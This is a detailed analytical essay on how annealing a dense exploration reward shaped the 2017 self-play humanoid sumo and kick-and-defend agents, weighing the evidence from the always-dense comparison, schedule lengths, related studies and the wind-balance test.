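After α reaches zero, the agents still meet older saved versions of themselves from the dense phase, when standing still earned a high reward. If the program draws opponents from the whole history, they never stop meeting these versions completely. If it draws only from the most recent half of that history, these versions disappear once training has run for twice as long as the annealing.

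Bansal and colleagues report that runs with different random seeds often produced somewhat different behaviour. In one sumo run, an agent learned to charge and its opponent learned to step aside at the edge of the ring. The competition reward was the same in every run, so it does not determine the final policy by itself. This is evidence that the course of training affects the final policy, but it doesn't show how much the exploration reward shapes that course.

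Even potential-based shaping, which leaves the agent's goal unchanged, affects how the agent learns. *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) proves that, for some learning methods, this shaping has the same effect as starting the agent with different estimates of how good each action is.

### Constraining the dense reward instead of fading it

A reward that leaves the best policy unchanged can still be a poor aid to learning. Forbes and colleagues tested several such methods, including the one with the linearly fading weight, on *Montezuma's Revenge*, a video game in which rewards are very rare. They used a bonus for reaching unfamiliar situations as the extra reward. None of the existing methods did better than keeping the bonus constant. Their own method corrects the bonus only where it would make a worse action look better than the best one,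 and in their tests it outperformed the constant bonus.

Lee, Hong and Agrawal (2025), in *Going Beyond Heuristics by Imposing Policy Improvement as a Constraint*, drop the requirement that the best policy stay the same. They train two policies. One learns only from the designer's dense reward, and the other learns from both rewards but has to do at least as well on the actual task as the first. The program increases the weight on the task reward when the second policy falls behind and lowers it when that policy is ahead. This weight depends on measured performance, whereas α falls on schedule however well the agents are doing.

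Lee and colleagues found that this method scored highest on 29 simulated robotics tasks with carefully designed dense rewards. Potential-based shaping did no better than the task reward alone, despite its guarantee. A plain mixture of the two rewards did slightly worse than the dense reward alone. HuRL, which adjusts the weight on the dense reward at each iteration, beat the task reward alone but not the dense reward alone.

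These tasks had a single learner, so a policy's scores were comparable throughout training. In sumo, an agent's win rate depends on its opponent, and an agent playing against a copy of itself wins no more than half its games, however skilled it becomes. To apply the constraint in sumo, a designer would have to choose a set of opponents for comparing the two policies and update it as the agents improved, whereas annealing α linearly requires no such comparison.

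## The experiment that left the dense reward on

With the assumed numbers above, two humanoids that never lose their exploration reward both do better by standing still than by fighting. Bansal and colleagues tested how much the exploration reward had shaped the finished agents' play by having always-dense agents compete against annealed ones.

The paper describes the always-dense agents as trained "without curriculum". It also uses "curriculum" for the gradual increase in random starting positions and for the increasingly strong opponents that self-play provides. Judging by the description of the test, the always-dense agents lacked only the annealing.

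### The matches

The team matched annealed agents against always-dense ones at intervals during training in humanoid sumo, ant sumo and kick-and-defend, and averaged the win rates over 800 games. Kick-and-defend needed two pairings, one with an annealed kicker against an always-dense defender and one with the roles reversed.

The annealed agents won "by a margin". The paper plots the win rates over training, but its text doesn't give a number for the margin.

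Over 800 games, luck alone usually shifts a win rate near 50 per cent by at most about 3.5 percentage points in either direction, so a larger gap is unlikely to come from luck in individual games.

Win rates in sumo are hard to interpret because some games have no winner. When Bansal and colleagues compared ways of choosing opponents, between 8 and 28 per cent of humanoid games and between 18 and 29 per cent of ant games ended without a winner, depending on the pairing. If an annealed agent wins 60 per cent of its games against an always-dense one, the other 40 per cent could be mostly losses or mostly draws. For example, an always-dense agent that only stands in the middle might be hard to beat even if it almost never wins.

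Kick-and-defend always has a winner, but there is no reason to expect two equally good players to win half the games each. The annealed kicker's win rate against an always-dense defender therefore means little without its win rate against an annealed defender. Motionless bodies beat the trained 2017 kickers so often that a defender that won 40 per cent of its games might be no better than a motionless body.

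The paper describes two of the four possible pairings of annealed and always-dense kickers and defenders. If annealed kickers score more against always-dense defenders than always-dense kickers score against annealed defenders, annealing has helped overall. Those two figures can't show whether it helped the kicker or the defender more.

### What the always-dense agents did

The paper also describes how the always-dense agents played. Each behaviour corresponds to at least one term in the exploration reward:

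| Agent | Behaviour | Terms that reward it |
|---|---|---|
| Sumo | Stands and moves towards the centre | Standing bonus, penalty for distance from the centre |
| Defender | Stands up but does not learn to defend | Standing bonus |
| Kicker | Carries the ball to the goal instead of kicking it | Forward velocity, penalties for distance from the ball and for the ball's distance from the goal line |

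The team published videos of kick-and-defend agents and a humanoid sumo agent trained this way. The written description of sumo doesn't distinguish between humanoids and ants.

The sumo agents fit the reward formula best. Moving to the centre does not by itself show that the reward was bad, because the centre is the safest place in the ring, and the kneeling opponents that Gleave and colleagues trained settled there without any dense reward. The always-dense agents "just" stood and moved to the centre even though they could also gain 1000 points by winning, which is stronger evidence.

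The defender is harder to explain because standing and defending barely conflict. A defender that stops the ball while upright keeps its standing bonus and receives at least 2000 more points at the end of the game than one that lets the ball in.

Even a dive can be worthwhile if it stops the ball often enough. Suppose a dive leaves the defender on the ground for the last 50 steps of a game. The defender loses 10 points per step by being down instead of up, or about 443 points discounted to the moment of the dive. If the dive stops the ball, the defender's final reward changes from −1000 to +1500, including the 500 for touching the ball. That gain, discounted to the same moment, is about 1946 points. If standing still never stopped the ball, diving would be the better choice as long as it worked at least 23 per cent of the time.

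So the reward formula gave the defender good reason to defend, and the failure looks more like a problem of learning. The standing bonus arrives at every step and responds immediately to how the defender moves its legs, whereas a save affects the reward only later and also depends on the kicker. Or perhaps the defender's training partner didn't kick, so it rarely faced a shot worth practising against.

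Similarly, the kicker's habit of carrying the ball could come from the dense reward, from its opponent's passivity, or from both. The distance penalties favour keeping the ball close, but carrying it is also a sensible tactic under the competition reward alone when the defender doesn't defend. Bansal and colleagues add that an annealed defender easily beats the carrying kicker, as one would expect if the kicker had never needed to get past anyone.

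### Weak training partners

The same problem affects the whole comparison, because always-dense agents trained against one another and so faced opponents that mostly stood around, while annealed agents faced opponents that were increasingly trying to beat them. An always-dense agent might lose because its own reward steered it away from fighting, or because it never practised against a good opponent.

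Someone deciding whether to anneal the reward in a new self-play project may not need to separate these causes, since leaving the dense reward on would affect both players anyway. But a researcher would need to separate them to find out what a permanent dense reward does to an individual learner, for example by training an always-dense agent against annealed opponents. If the agent learned to fight back, weak training opponents would explain much of the gap. If it still stood in the middle and lost, its own reward would be the more likely cause.

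The annealed agents probably had another advantage. They trained against older versions of themselves, including some from the dense phase that probably behaved somewhat like always-dense agents. The always-dense agents had no comparable practice against fighters.

OpenAI reports that agents trained together developed policies tailored to each other and failed against opponents with different characteristics. According to Bansal and colleagues, this could happen even when the new opponent had been trained the same way from a different random seed. They addressed this by training several policies at once and having them play each other, but they do not say whether the agents in the always-dense test were trained this way.

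A direct match also doesn't show how either agent would do against other opponents. For example, one of the 2017 sumo agents usually fell over while trying to tackle the kneeling opponents. An always-dense agent that stayed where it was might avoid that fall, and could then do better against a kneeling opponent than an annealed agent that easily beats it in a direct match. This is speculation, but it shows why a win over one type of opponent is weak evidence of general skill.

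### The number of runs

The paper does not state how many times the team trained each kind of agent for this test. Playing 800 games reduces the effect of luck in the matches but not in training, and training runs in these games vary. Bansal and colleagues note that an agent training alone in self-play may occasionally get stuck with poor behaviour. If they trained only one always-dense agent for each game, some of its weakness could come from an unlucky run.

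Large margins can also arise between agents trained with the same reward. In the comparison of opponent choices, humanoids trained against the more recent half of their past opponents won 73 per cent of games against humanoids whose opponents were drawn from the whole history, and lost 16 per cent. Without repeated runs, a big win for the annealed agents would therefore not show how much of the margin came from annealing.

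Bad luck is a less likely explanation because the result was the same for two bodies in sumo and for both roles in kick-and-defend. Several runs would have had to go wrong in the same direction. It is therefore fairly believable that annealing helped, but the size of the benefit remains uncertain.

How the team chose which agents to test could also matter. In a different comparison, they trained three agents and picked the one with the highest average training reward over the last 500 iterations. That rule would work badly for always-dense agents because their training reward includes the points for standing, so the highest scorer might just be the best at standing. The paper does not say whether the team used this rule here.

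### Larger rewards and a different start

The size of the always-dense agents' reward, twice the mix at α = 0.5, could also have affected how well they learned.

Some details of the training make a large effect unlikely. The team kept the policy separate from the network that estimates future reward, so larger errors in the estimates would not directly disturb the policy's parameters. They also updated the networks with Adam, which divides each change by the recent size of the gradients (the signals for how to adjust the network) and so cancels most of the effect of doubling every reward.

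Doubling the rewards might still have some effect. The team added a penalty on large network parameters, known as L2 regularization, and found it useful. If the rewards double and the penalty stays the same, the penalty has relatively less influence. Many versions of PPO avoid this problem by rescaling their estimates of how good each action was before updating the policy, but the paper doesn't specify whether this one did. Training agents with α fixed at 0.5 would have been a simple check, since their rewards would favor the same behavior as those of the always-dense agents but be half as large.

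The start of training differed as well. Annealed agents began with no competition reward, so they could learn to stand before results counted for much. Always-dense agents faced the full +1000 or −1000 from the first iteration, when the result depended largely on which beginner fell first. Those swings could have made it harder to learn which movements helped them stay up. To isolate the effect of the ending, the team could have started both groups on the same falling α and stopped lowering it halfway for one of them.

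A noisy start might also explain the paper's claim that agents needed more samples to learn without annealing. The claim is somewhat surprising, because frequent rewards usually speed up learning and the always-dense agents kept theirs throughout training. However, Bansal and colleagues don't report how many more samples the agents needed or what level of play counted as having learned. Win rates against annealed agents can't show how quickly the always-dense agents learned, because both players keep changing and an agent could improve steadily while its win rate fell.

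### How much credit competition deserves

Bansal and colleagues conclude that the learned behaviours are "mostly a result of the natural curriculum" created by competition, rather than of the dense reward. They give two reasons.

Many of the behaviours had no reward of their own, since the reward formulas contain no term for a tackle, a duck or a feint. But the exploration reward could still contribute to these behaviours indirectly, because a humanoid has to stay upright before it can tackle anyone.

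Their other reason is the always-dense test, which supports a narrower conclusion than the one they draw. Both groups trained by self-play and received a reward for winning. The deliberate difference between them was how the rewards were weighted over time. The test is good evidence that leaving this particular dense reward on made the agents play worse, but it can't measure what self-play contributed, because both groups used it.

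The team's interpretation has a reasonable defence, since self-play produces harder opponents only if the players are trying to beat each other. If a permanent dense reward makes both players passive, neither puts much pressure on the other, and the skills that depend on that pressure don't develop. The passive sumo agents fit this account well, but they also fit a simpler one, in which agents learn whatever earns them the most reward and improving opponents play no special part. To tell the two apart, researchers could anneal the reward as before but train the agents against opponents that never improve. If tackles and feints still appeared, the simpler account would be more plausible.

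The comparison of opponent choices is more direct evidence about the role of competition, because those agents had the same reward but trained against different opponents. The choice of opponents clearly affected how strong the humanoids became. But every agent in that comparison used some form of self-play, and the results measure strength, so they don't show where particular behaviours came from.

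The team also found that a sumo humanoid withstood simulated wind better than a humanoid trained only to walk. The walking humanoid had no opponent and trained with a different reward, so the wind test can't separate the effects of competition and reward either.

### An earlier result with single agents

Bansal and colleagues noted a similar result in *Hindsight Experience Replay*, a 2017 paper by Andrychowicz and colleagues. In that paper, agents trained without opponents did better with a sparse reward for success than with a dense reward designed by hand.

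The parallel is loose because Andrychowicz and colleagues used a method designed for learning from sparse rewards. When an attempt failed, their program also treated it as a successful attempt at whatever the agent had achieved, so the agent could learn from failures too. The sumo and kick-and-defend agents trained without this method and relied on a dense reward to start learning. Both results suggest that a handwritten reward can be a poor permanent objective, but only the sumo and kick-and-defend experiments used one as a temporary aid.

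In the robotics tasks that Lee and colleagues used, training on carefully designed dense rewards alone worked better than training on the task reward alone. A permanent dense reward designed as carefully for sumo or kick-and-defend might have hurt performance less.

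## How long the dense reward lasted, and what is known of shorter and longer schedules

The always-dense agents kept their exploration reward throughout training. For the annealed agents, Bansal and colleagues lowered α from 1 to 0 over 500 iterations in sumo, Run to Goal and You Shall Not Pass, and over 1,000 iterations in kick-and-defend. At 409,600 samples per iteration, annealing took 204.8 million samples in the first three games and 409.6 million in kick-and-defend. If each sample is one time step, and the 2017 humanoid used the same 0.015-second step as Gymnasium's, the shorter schedule covers about 36 days of simulated time.

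In sumo, α dropped by 0.002 per iteration. With the numbers assumed in the earlier sumo example, no attack is worth making until about iteration 190, when α reaches 0.62. An agent with an even chance of winning gains nothing by attacking until about iteration 420.

### What share of training this was

Bansal and colleagues write that agents typically received the dense reward for only about 10 to 15 per cent of training. If 500 iterations is that share of a run, the run lasted roughly 3,300 to 5,000 iterations, or 1.4 to 2 billion samples. If the same share applied to kick-and-defend, its runs would have lasted about 6,700 to 10,000 iterations.

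Their comparison of ways to choose opponents in sumo implies a slightly longer run. After 3,000 iterations, the team tested the agents at 30 points, 100 iterations apart, which takes training to about iteration 6,000. The dense reward would have covered about 8 per cent of that run.

Gleave and colleagues give a smaller training total for the policies OpenAI released, between 680 and 1,360 million time steps. If one of their time steps is equivalent to one of the 2017 samples, that is only 1,660 to 3,320 iterations.

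| Source of the total | Total iterations | Share taken by 500 iterations | Share taken by 1,000 iterations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bansal and colleagues, stated share | 3,300–5,000 for the shorter schedule | 10–15% | 10–15%, if the same share applied |
| Bansal and colleagues, sumo opponent test | about 6,000 | 8% | not applicable |
| Gleave and colleagues, released policies | 1,660–3,320 | 15–30% | 30–60% |

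The figures for sumo roughly agree at 15 per cent, but those for kick-and-defend do not, since even the longest run Gleave and colleagues report would have had some dense reward for 30 per cent of its length.

The two teams may have counted differently. Each time step of a game can produce two samples, one for each player. If the 409,600 samples include both players' and Gleave and colleagues counted time steps, the released policies trained for 3,320 to 6,640 iterations. The shorter schedule would then cover 8 to 15 per cent of training, close to what Bansal and colleagues report, and the longer one 15 to 30 per cent. But the opponent was often an older saved version, and PPO learns from games played by the current policy, so it isn't obvious why the 409,600 would include the opponent's samples. The released policies could also come from shorter runs than the ones in the paper. Neither team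 explains how it counted, and the discrepancy remains unresolved.

The length of the annealing period also affected which opponents the agents faced, because they practised against earlier versions of themselves. If the program draws opponents evenly from the whole history, then by the end of training the share of opponents from the annealing period equals the share of training that annealing took up. In a sumo run of 6,000 iterations, that is about one opponent in twelve. In a kick-and-defend run of 1,660 iterations, it would be three in five. The agents would then have spent less than half of training on the competition reward alone, which would contradict the 2017 paper's description of agents that trained mostly on that reward.

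### Starting without any dense reward

With a schedule of length zero, the agents would receive only the competition reward from the first iteration. Bansal and colleagues call the exploration reward crucial but show no curve for agents trained without it. They also don't say which games and bodies they tested without it, or for how long.

An untrained kicker almost never wins, so the defender facing it wins by default. An untrained ant already stays on its feet. The exploration reward may therefore be necessary for some of these agents and only helpful for others.

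The opponents that Gleave and colleagues trained without any dense reward practiced for 20 million time steps, equal to about 49 of the 2017 iterations, or a tenth of the annealing period in sumo. That was enough to learn the stable kneeling position in humanoid sumo, but the same method performed poorly in ant sumo. Gleave and colleagues attribute the difference to the players' bodies. Their opponents won mainly by confusing the other player with their posture, and an ant's posture accounts for 15 of the numbers the other player observes, compared with 24 for a humanoid.

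A lack of basic fighting skill could also have contributed to the ants' poor results. An ant that can't win by confusing its opponent has to push it over or out of the ring. These ants had to learn to do that from wins and losses alone, against an opponent that had already trained for hundreds of millions of steps. The researchers chose the training length after seeing that further training brought little improvement, but they tuned most other settings on the two humanoid games. The result therefore can't show whether two untrained ants could learn sumo together without a dense reward.

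A more recent test gives stronger support to the claim that self-play needs some preparation. *RoboStriker* (2026) describes a humanoid boxing system in which agents go through a warm-up stage before self-play. The full system reached a hit rate of 0.685. A version that went straight to self-play reached only 0.050, which the researchers attribute to the rarity of reward. The full system won 98.5 per cent of matches between the two, according to an August 2026 version of the paper.

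Removing the boxers' warm-up is the closest test of a zero-length schedule for fighting humanoids, but the setups differ. The warm-up is a separate stage of training, whereas the 2017 agents played each other from the start while one reward faded into the other. Removing the warm-up also leaves the agents with less preparation of every kind. The collapse shows that these boxers couldn't learn from scratch by self-play under the conditions tested, but not how much dense reward they would have needed or how quickly it could have faded.

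Starting from the sparse reward can work well in a game without bodies to control. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes an agent for an online strategy game that learned only from winning and losing and played better than humans, although its self-play games lasted about 730 turns on average. The researchers compared runs with and without extra rewards, using four random seeds for each. After 24 hours of training, the runs with extra rewards led by an average of 150 points in Elo, a rating system best known from chess in which the difference between two ratings predicts the result of a match. That lead corresponds to an expected score of about 70 per cent. After 48 hours the lead had fallen to 90 points, or about 63 per cent, and the best run without extra rewards was ahead of two of the four runs with them.

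Sparse rewards did worse with an earlier agent for the same game. Its developers reported that self-play without extra rewards settled on an overly aggressive strategy that opponents could exploit. Their agent trained with extra rewards won 71.9 per cent of its games against the one trained without them. The researchers in the newer work suspect that the advantage of extra rewards keeps shrinking as training gets longer.

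A Generals.io player can make useful moves by chance from the first turn, so it makes sense that a dense reward mainly saves time there. An untrained humanoid falls before it can do anything useful, and more training without a dense reward might not help. But the shrinking lead suggests that a sumo schedule that looks better after 1,000 iterations may have no advantage after 6,000.

### Nobody varied the length in the 2017 games

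The 2017 paper doesn't compare schedule lengths in otherwise identical runs. α reaches zero after 500 iterations in sumo and 1,000 in kick-and-defend, but because these are different games, we can't conclude that sumo would have gone worse with 1,000 iterations or that kick-and-defend would have failed with 500. The only alternative schedule the paper reports results for is never removing the dense reward.

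Bansal and colleagues also don't explain how they chose 500 and 1,000 or say whether they tried other schedule lengths first. The numbers might be the best of several attempts, or just round numbers that worked.

Gleave and colleagues searched over batch size, learning rate and several other settings, but their training had no dense reward to fade, so their results don't show the effect of a shorter or longer schedule.

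If the schedule is too short, so that α reaches zero before a humanoid can stand reliably, most games still end with an agent falling over, and the result is weak evidence of which agent fought better. If it is too long, the agents get more practice at standing around, and they fill their stock of saved opponents with versions that do the same. With a fixed total amount of training, a longer schedule also leaves less time for the competition reward alone.

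Other studies of simulated bodies might give a rough idea of how much dense training is enough. *Policy Consolidation for Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2019), a study of how agents can avoid forgetting old skills, trained single humanoids on a dense reward for 50 million time steps. The sumo agents had collected twice that many samples by iteration 250, when α was still 0.5, so 500 iterations may have been more than a humanoid needed to learn to stand and move.

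But samples are a poor measure of how much an agent has learned. With batches of 5,120 samples and three passes, each iteration in the 2017 study updated the network 240 times, or 120,000 times over the 500 iterations. The settings in the 2019 study imply about 15.6 million updates for a single humanoid, each based on only 32 samples. The sumo agents had four times as many samples during annealing but less than a hundredth as many updates, so it is unclear from these numbers which had more opportunity to learn to stand.

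### Why bodies and games may need different lengths

Bansal and colleagues annealed the dense reward over 500 iterations in sumo for both ants and humanoids. However, their explanation of why ants from early in training are still useful opponents, while early humanoids are not, suggests that the two bodies might do best with different schedules.

Humanoids have to learn to stand before they can learn much about fighting from the competition reward. An untrained ant already resists a push somewhat, so an opponent that learns to push better should win more often. Ants might therefore learn with a shorter schedule, or perhaps without one. The team's explanation was about opponents, however, and they didn't test whether it also applies to schedule length.

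Differences in game length between the bodies have the opposite effect. Each iteration contains a fixed number of samples, so longer games mean fewer results. If games last 20 steps because somebody falls, 409,600 samples contain about 20,000 results, compared with about 800 if games last 500 steps. Beginner ants that stay upright and rarely push each other out would have long games and produce fewer results per iteration than beginner humanoids, even if each result is more informative.

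Kick-and-defend requires a longer chain of skills than sumo, which might be enough to justify a longer schedule. In sumo, humanoids can affect the result as soon as they can keep their balance and bump into each other.

Kick-and-defend had a second curriculum running at the same time, which gradually increased the random variation in the ball and player positions. The team used the same approach in the other games and also suggests varying the ring size in sumo, but it reports trouble with too much early variation only for kick-and-defend.

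The exploration reward helps agents learn from this second curriculum. When the ball starts somewhere new, a kicker still penalized for its distance from the ball gets feedback at every step on whether it is getting closer. After α reaches zero, it has to learn how to reach the new position from goals and misses alone. One could therefore expect the dense reward to last at least until the positions vary widely, which may be why the team chose 1,000 iterations. But the paper doesn't give the timetable for the variation, so it is unclear which curriculum finished first.

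To find out whether the two timetables depend on each other, researchers would have to change one while holding the other fixed. If they only shortened the annealing and the kicker got worse, they still wouldn't know whether it had lacked time to learn to walk or had lost the dense reward just as the ball started to move around.

### Schedules in related games

Later researchers have used other schedules in similar games. *Policy Consolidation for Continual Reinforcement Learning* trained ants by self-play for 600 million time steps in RoboSumo, the related set of sumo games, and reduced the weight on the dense reward linearly to zero over the first 15 per cent of games. If games had the same average length throughout, that is about 90 million time steps, less than half of what the 2017 schedule gave the ants, but as a share of training it matches the top of the range that Bansal and colleagues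 report. The researchers cite the 2017 work for the idea and don't compare 15 per cent with any other share. *CompetEvo* (2024) also fixes in advance when the dense reward will end.

*Emergent Coordination Through Competition* (2019), a study of simulated soccer in MuJoCo, has no such timetable. The researchers added small rewards for moving towards the ball and for moving the ball towards the opponents' goal. Agents with these rewards soon began beating a very weak test opponent, earlier than agents without them did. An evolutionary procedure adjusted the weights across a population of agents during training, and the weight on moving towards the ball quickly became less important relative to the others. This fits the idea that a reward for basic movement is most useful early on. But the procedure didn't have to reduce any weight to zero, so the study can't show when to remove a dense reward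 completely.

A third approach ties the weight to how well the agent is doing. Huynh, Cao and Wu (2024), in *Multi-Agent Training for Pommerman*, applied it to a video game in which two teams of two try to eliminate each other with bombs. They kept the 2017 mixing rule but set the weight on the dense reward to

α = 1 − tanh(1.2x),

where x is the average number of enemies eliminated per game, from 0 to 2. The function tanh starts at 0 and levels off towards 1, so α is 1 for an agent that eliminates nobody, about 0.17 for one that eliminates one enemy per game, and about 0.02 for one that eliminates both.

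The agent first trained against three scripted opponents of increasing difficulty, moving on each time it won 55 per cent of its games. Its results dropped against the second opponent, which moved around and dodged explosions, and α went back up, so the agent again earned more for collecting items and placing bombs. It eventually beat all three. Both this agent and a comparison agent whose α fell linearly beat the first opponent after about 5 million time steps, but the comparison agent got stuck on the second.

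This is the only direct comparison in these studies between two ways of fading the dense reward, and it is narrow. Huynh and colleagues describe a single model with linear annealing and acknowledge that a different linear schedule could have done better. Their opponents also became harder in sudden jumps, which puts a weight that can only fall at a disadvantage, whereas opponents in self-play usually improve more gradually. Huynh and colleagues dropped the dense reward altogether when they moved on to self-play.

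In sumo, a rule like theirs could keep the dense reward on indefinitely. Two humanoids that stand still until time runs out never win, so a weight tied to winning would stay at 1, where standing still is the better choice. The 2017 schedule avoids this because α falls whether or not anybody is winning. Tying α to how long an agent can stay on its feet might avoid it too, since even a passive humanoid would eventually stay up long enough to lose its dense reward.

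## Behaviours seen late in training

In a sumo run of 5,000 iterations, agents played the last 4,500 with no reward for standing or staying near the middle of the ring. Bansal and colleagues describe how their trained agents played, and they published videos of the highlights. Their descriptions are the main evidence of which early habits survived without the exploration reward, and which behaviours the agents learned even though that reward had never encouraged them.

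### What the agents did

In sumo, humanoids adopted a stable fighting stance and learned to knock their opponents with their heads. In another run, one agent charged and the other stepped out of its way at the edge of the ring. Quartz's *When AI learns to sumo wrestle*, a news report from the day the paper came out, describes the humanoids lowering their heads and torsos, holding their arms out to the side, and using their arms to hook opponents and move them towards the edge.

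Bansal and colleagues write that ants used several strategies in sumo too, but they don't describe any. In Run to Goal, they saw ants block opponents and topple them with their legs.

The kicker in kick-and-defend could walk to a ball in varying positions and kick it high with its foot, and it tried to avoid the defender. Near the ball, it moved quickly left and right, which the researchers interpret as an attempt to fool the defender. The defender moved in response to the kicker and used its hands and legs to block the ball.

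OpenAI also lists catching the ball and diving for it. The humanoid has no wrist or finger joints, so "catching" presumably means stopping or trapping the ball with the arms.

### Which of these the exploration reward had paid for

| Behaviour | Effect on the exploration reward | Reported in |
|---|---|---|
| Standing | Raised it by 10 points per step compared with lying down (humanoid) | Both kinds of agent |
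| Walking to the ball | Raised it | Annealed kickers |
| Kicking the ball high | Raised it if the ball got closer to the goal line; height made no difference | Annealed kickers |
| Blocking the ball | Raised it by keeping the ball away from the goal line | Annealed defenders |
| Charging, blows with the head | No reward; contact and leaving the centre both lowered it | Annealed sumo agents |
| Stepping aside at the edge | No reward; distance from the centre lowered it | Annealed sumo agents |
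| Quick left-right movement near the ball | No reward; the motor effort lowered it slightly | Annealed kickers |
| Waiting at the centre | Raised it | Always-dense sumo agents |
| Carrying the ball to the goal | Raised it | Always-dense kickers |

Agents still stood and walked to the ball after α reached zero, which is unsurprising because both behaviours help an agent win. They had earned exploration reward for both earlier in training, so this can't show whether they would have learned these skills without that reward.

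The defender's ability to stay upright is weaker evidence than the kicker's or the sumo agent's, because its 500-point reward for finishing a successful defence upright was never annealed.

The low stance in sumo may be more interesting. A humanoid that bent its knees slightly would have kept the standing bonus, but one whose body sank below a height of 1.0 would have lost 10 points per step at the start of training. If the finished agents fought from below 1.0, they had adopted a posture that the exploration reward penalized. Quartz gives no heights, but anyone who can get the old software running could measure them using the released sumo policies, without training new ones.

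No part of the exploration reward gave points for charges, head blows, dodges or feints, and most of these would have lost the agent points. For example, luring an opponent to the edge lost points while the exploration reward still penalised distance from the centre. These behaviours therefore can't be direct leftovers from the exploration reward, and they are the best observational evidence that the agents learned something from the competition reward itself.

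The origin of high kicks and blocks is less clear. The exploration reward already gave the two players opposing incentives over the ball's distance from the goal line, so both had some incentive to learn crude versions of these skills before the match result counted for much. The defender's bonus for touching the ball also didn't fade. Only the height of the kick clearly came from something other than the exploration reward, since that reward's formula uses the ball's position on the ground.

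Bansal and colleagues describe agents waiting at the centre or carrying the ball only when those agents kept the dense reward throughout training. This fits the idea that annealing removes habits that don't help an agent win, but it is weak evidence that annealed agents lacked these habits, since they could have gone unreported. In some of the drawn sumo games from the team's other tests, both agents could have been waiting for time to run out. The researchers don't say how long annealed agents stood at the centre.

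### Is a feint really a feint?

Calling the kicker's quick steps a feint implies that they mislead the defender, but they might just be how this particular body lines up a shot. The paper doesn't report how often the defender moved to the wrong side, or compare the kicker's scoring rate with and without the steps, either of which could have helped distinguish the two explanations.

The dodge in sumo is easier to recognize on video because the charging opponent goes over the edge. But according to Quartz, the team didn't know whether the agent had predicted that stepping aside would help it win or had done it by accident and been rewarded.

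The training method reinforces any random movement that happens to win, so an agent can learn to dodge without first predicting anything. The trained network might still do something that deserves to be called prediction, but a video of the dodge can't show whether it does.

There is better evidence that the agents react to each other at all. Gleave and colleagues took some of the released policies and replaced their readings of the opponent's position with fixed values, which in effect blinded them to the other player. The blinded agents did worse than usual against ordinary opponents. In You Shall Not Pass, for example, the blocker won 78 per cent of games against a blinded runner and 47 per cent against one that could see. If the runner had been ignoring the blocker, blinding it would not have made it lose more often.

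Blinding the defender could also test the kicker's feint, in which it steps left and right. If a blinded defender saved more shots than a sighted one, the steps must be misleading the sighted defender. If it saved fewer, the defender gains more from watching the kicker than it loses by being fooled, and the feint may have little effect.

### Balance in the wind

Most of these observations are qualitative. The exception is a balance test in which Bansal and colleagues removed a sumo-trained humanoid's opponent and pushed the humanoid with simulated wind.

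Each episode lasted at most 500 time steps, or 7.5 seconds at the step length of Gymnasium's humanoid. The agent had 50 steps to settle before the first gust, and another gust followed every 50 steps. Each gust began at full force and lost 10 per cent of its strength per step, so it had almost vanished by the time the next one came. The wind blew outwards from the centre of the ring in half the episodes and inwards in the other half. An episode ended early if the agent fell, meaning that its body dropped to a height of 0.5 or less, or if the wind pushed it out of the arena.

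For comparison, the team trained another humanoid alone on the standard walking task, again using PPO and the same kind of recurrent network. The wind pushed it forward in half the episodes and backward in the rest.

The team ran 200 episodes at each of five forces. The table gives the average number of steps before the episode ended, with the standard deviation. The last column leaves out the 50 calm steps at the start.

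| Force of each gust | Sumo humanoid | Walking humanoid | Ratio of survival times after the first gust |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 372 ± 146 | 179 ± 54 | 2.5 |
| 300 | 327 ± 150 | 139 ± 42 | 3.1 |
| 400 | 247 ± 143 | 116 ± 32 | 3.0 |
| 500 | 181 ± 114 | 103 ± 23 | 2.5 |
| 600 | 123 ± 57 | 95 ± 20 | 1.6 |

The sumo humanoid lasted longer at every force. Even at 600, where the gap is smallest, the difference of 28 steps is more than six times what chance variation between episodes would typically produce. At 200, the table probably understates the sumo agent's advantage, because an average of 372 steps with a spread of 146 suggests that many episodes were cut off at the 500-step limit.

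OpenAI's plain-language account says the sumo agent "managed to stay upright" while agents trained to walk "would fall over immediately". The measured contrast was less sharp. "Immediately" roughly fits the walker at force 600, where it fell on average 45 steps, or about 0.7 seconds, after the first gust. At force 200 it fell on average 129 steps after the first gust, which is almost 2 seconds and later than the third gust. The sumo agent didn't reliably stay up either. At force 600 its episodes ended on average 73 steps after the wind began, and even at 200 many ended before the time limit.

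The paper doesn't include a run without wind, and a walking humanoid may trip on its own, so it is hard to say how many of the walker's falls the wind caused.

The sumo agent normally receives its opponent's relative position and joint angles as inputs. The researchers set these to zero, which taken literally would mean an opponent standing in exactly the same place as the agent. The agent's balance evidently didn't depend much on sensible information about the opponent, although it might have balanced even better if its network had been adjusted to being alone.

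The wind test leaves a large gap in the evidence about annealing, though, because it didn't include an always-dense sumo agent. Such an agent would have been rewarded throughout training for staying upright near the centre, which is very close to what the test measures, so it might have done as well as the annealed agent, or better. But its training opponents mostly stood around, so it would have had less practice at being shoved. If it had matched the annealed agent, the dense reward alone could explain the good balance, whereas practice in real fights would be the more likely explanation if it had fallen much sooner.

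The walker is a poor substitute because it had a different reward and no opponent, and it was moving when the gusts hit. The paper doesn't report how long the walker trained, or whether the team repeated the test with sumo agents from other runs.

### How much the runs differed

The head blows and the dodge at the edge come from different runs, so the list of sumo behaviours does not describe a single agent. The paper doesn't report how many runs the team watched or how many produced either behaviour, so the highlights don't show how common each one was across runs.

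Later measurements on the released policies suggest that runs differed greatly, at least for sumo humanoids. Gleave and colleagues trained a separate opponent against each of the three released policies. One opponent knelt and made its target fall over in 88 per cent of games, while the other two opponents won only 62 and 45 per cent of theirs. The first policy was therefore much more prone to tackling a stable opponent and falling over.

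The same researchers recorded the internal activity of one policy while it played a familiar opponent, fitted a statistical model to that activity, and checked how well the model predicted the policy's activity against other opponents. In most cases, opponents from other training runs produced activity almost as typical as the familiar opponent did, but in humanoid sumo they produced activity as unusual as an opponent that moved at random. Humanoid sumo policies from different runs therefore probably fought in quite different ways, although network activity is only an indirect measure of how an opponent behaves.

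Ants seem to vary less than humanoids from one training run to another. When Bansal and colleagues trained three sumo policies together and had them play each other, the best humanoid from the group did much better than the best of three trained separately, while the ants did about equally well either way. The team suspects that ants from different runs behave too similarly for the extra variety to help. If so, a video of one ant is a better guide to other ants than a video of one humanoid is to other humanoids. Unfortunately, nearly all the descriptions of sumo are of humanoids.

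The agents were skilled against familiar opponents but not robust in general. Gleave and colleagues later found that unusual opponents could reliably beat most of the released policies.

### When the behaviours appeared

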